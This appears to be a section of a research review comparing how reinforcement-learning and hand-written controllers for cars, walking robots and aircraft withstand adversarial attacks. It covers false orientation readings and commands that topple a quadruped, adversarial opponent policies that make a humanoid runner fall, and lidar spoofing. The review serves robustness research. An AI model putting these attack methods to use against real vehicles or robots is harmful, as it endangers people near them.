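Errors in a closed loop can build up under any type of controller. A car that holds a heading wrong by 3° at 15 metres per second drifts sideways by about 0.8 metres every second. Whether a neural network or a hand-written rule is steering, the car will leave its lane within a few seconds unless another reading corrects the error. Physical limits can also prevent an attack from succeeding. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which attacks that fooled a network often did not make the vehicle fail, largely because the attacks ignored limits such as how fast a car can brake or turn its wheels.

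A useful question is whether an RL controller fails sooner than a hand-written one under the same false readings. In a survey, Ilahi and colleagues write that RL works better than classical methods for navigation but is more vulnerable to attack. The remark introduces work by Yang and colleagues, who attacked deep RL policies in tasks that included a small self-driving car. The survey gives no figures for the comparison and doesn't name the classical methods, so the remark is weak evidence that RL controllers fail sooner.

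A newer study, *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), attacked both kinds of controller on four-legged walking robots, which need constant correction to stay upright. Its main target was an RL policy that a team had used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots in tunnels and caves. The attacker could make the robot's estimate of its own orientation wrong by up to 3° and send it misleading commands about where to walk.

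The robot lost its balance in simulation and in reality, where the researchers stopped the test before it hit the floor. It stayed up when they limited the orientation error to 2°. Errors of almost 3° occur naturally even on a flat indoor floor, so the attack did not need unrealistic readings. But within the limits they allowed, false orientation alone never toppled the robot, so an attacker who could only spoof a sensor would have failed. False commands alone and small pushes alone also failed to topple it, but any two of the three together succeeded.

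Calculated attacks were far more effective than random pushes or human attackers. In a test with a simpler RL policy, random pushes no stronger than the calculated ones never made the simulated robot fall in 1,000 trials. Shi and colleagues then gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple it by pushing it and changing its commands. Three succeeded, and the fastest took 4 seconds on average. A trained attack policy took 1.4 seconds, which would leave a human supervisor almost no time to step in.

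They also attacked a model predictive controller, which repeatedly plans the robot's movements with a physical model written by engineers. The robot fell again, under the same limits on false orientation and commands. Controllers without neural networks can therefore also be vulnerable to small, well-chosen errors. The test doesn't show which kind of controller is more robust, because they ran it only in simulation and on a different robot, and didn't report a failure rate.

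The RL controller's one advantage was that it could be retrained to resist attacks. Shi and colleagues retrained it with the attacker present in a small share of the practice runs, and it then withstood new attacks with orientation errors of up to 5°, with no noticeable loss of walking accuracy. An engineer would have to redesign a hand-written controller to get the same improvement.

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) found similar results with a simulated aircraft. It compared an RL controller with a conventional one while an adversary changed how the aircraft responded to the air. Over 1,000 trials, the RL controller strayed from its path by 2.77 metres on average and the conventional one by 5.96 metres. With random changes instead of adversarial ones, the figures were 2.29 and 4.98 metres. The RL controller was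 more accurate under both kinds of change, but it was no more resistant to attack, since the adversary increased both controllers' errors by about a fifth compared with random changes.

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) cites several studies in which RL produced robust behaviour in robots and control systems. But the examples include added defences, such as the penalty of Zhang, Chen and colleagues and the worst-case rule of Lütjens and colleagues, so they are evidence that engineers can protect RL policies, not that the policies are inherently robust.

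The newer tests neither confirm nor refute that RL controllers are easier to disrupt, because none of them compares an RL policy with a hand-written controller in the same vehicle under the same false distances. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) comes close by testing three learned drivers on the same recorded traffic at junctions, but all three learned by imitation, not RL.

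### Odd behaviour instead of false readings

In MIT Technology Review's *Reinforcement-learning AIs are vulnerable to a new kind of attack*, Adam Gleave, then a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, says he is "a bit skeptical" that small added errors are a realistic threat. An attacker usually can't write directly into a vehicle's observations. *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) notes that other drivers cannot add noise to arbitrary pixels or make a building disappear. They can, however, behave strangely, and the vehicle's sensors will record this accurately.

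Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, tested this idea with simulated humanoid robots that played two-player games, such as a penalty shoot-out and sumo wrestling. The victims had trained for at least 680 million steps by self-play, in which a policy practises against earlier versions of its opponent. The researchers then trained an opponent for 20 million steps to beat one particular victim. They had only black-box access, meaning they could play against the victim as often as they liked but could not see inside it.

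In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. The trained blocker never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner often fell over without being touched. To find out why, the researchers also tested a runner that saw a fixed position in place of the blocker's real one. The table gives the percentage of games that the blocker won.

| Blocker | Runner sees the blocker | Runner does not see the blocker |
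|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47 | 78 |
| Trained against this runner | 86 | 1 |

A runner does better against an ordinary blocker when it can see the blocker, but far better against the trained blocker when it cannot. The trained blocker therefore won through what the runner observed, not by getting in its way. Unusual behavior alone was not enough, since a blocker that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games. The attack was weaker in sumo, where a player who falls loses, and beat two of the three victims less often than ordinary opponents did.

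Training the victim against its attacker made the victim robust to that attacker but slightly worse against ordinary opponents. Repeating the attack produced a new opponent that could beat the retrained victim, but this one won by tripping it up, which is closer to how an ordinary opponent would win.

If Gleave and colleagues' attack works on a road, comparing one sensor with another would expose neither it nor Wang and colleagues' backdoor. Gleave and colleagues' attack also needed no access to the victim's training, whereas an attacker had to plant the backdoor first.

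The study did not test driving. In a game that one side must lose, a good policy should not be easy to exploit, but driving is partly cooperative, so even the best possible policy may be exploitable. Anyone who keeps stepping into the road can hold up a careful car indefinitely, and the car is right to stop each time. A road test would have to distinguish this nuisance from a real fault, such as a car swerving into a wall because somebody waved their arms. MIT Technology Review mentions an arm-waving pedestrian as a possible danger, but this is speculation.

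Vehicles that observe more are probably also easier to mislead. Gleave and colleagues found victims easier to mislead when the opponent had a humanoid body than when it had a four-legged one with fewer joints to observe. The policies in the left-turn studies received no images, so waving arms could not affect them, although odd driving could. An end-to-end policy with a camera would observe both.

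Other models may share this weakness. Gleave told MIT Technology Review that developers typically train and test RL policies in the same environment, whereas they test other models on unseen data. Testing RL policies this way misses odd situations, but developers can change the practice. Recorded human driving also contains few odd situations such as people lying in contorted positions.

Since Gleave expressed these doubts, Sato and colleagues have made a mock-up car disappear from a vehicle's lidar, though an ordinary driver still can't make a building disappear. Their attack made a large change to the lidar readings rather than adding small noise, so it doesn't contradict Gleave's view, but it does mean that an attacker beside the road can do more than behave strangely.

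### Where companies use reinforcement learning

Every RL policy learns before it drives, so the attack surface of a real vehicle depends in practice on how much of its driving software RL has shaped and whether anything checks the RL policy's decisions.

*Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025), from the driverless-taxi company Waymo, presents RL as part of the training of the company's main driving model. A separate system, the Critic, evaluates the driving, and its feedback helps to train the model. In the vehicle, the model combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. A further step validates the safety of its decisions, so the model alone does not determine what the car does.

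Reinforcement-learning (RL) controllers practice in simulation. In *The Waymo World Model*, Waymo (2026) reports that its software drives billions of virtual miles, with camera and lidar data that a generative model can produce. Recorded drives are not enough for RL because the other vehicles in a recording do not react to what the car does (Waymo, 2026).

Under this arrangement, the points of attack unique to RL, the reward and the practice, are inside the company, so an attacker would need an insider or a break-in to reach them. An attacker at the roadside with a laser faces the finished model, several kinds of sensor and the safety check, and would have much the same task if the model had learned only by imitation.

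According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo argues that its competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end models introduces risks. The results of Bouzidi and colleagues support this for planners without a safety check, though Waymo has an obvious interest in the argument. Axios also reports that Waymo's cars have driven 200 million autonomous miles. That is good evidence about ordinary driving but weak evidence about attacks, which have presumably been rare.

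Other companies' use of RL is less clear. Demontis and colleagues name Tesla alongside Waymo, but only in passing. It is also unclear how much commercial delivery robots and drones use RL. Jung and colleagues attacked RL-controlled drones, as did Zongo and Wei, but those drones existed only in simulators. The walking robot that Shi and colleagues attacked is a clearer case of direct control. Its RL policy determined how the legs moved on a real robot, and a team relied on it underground.
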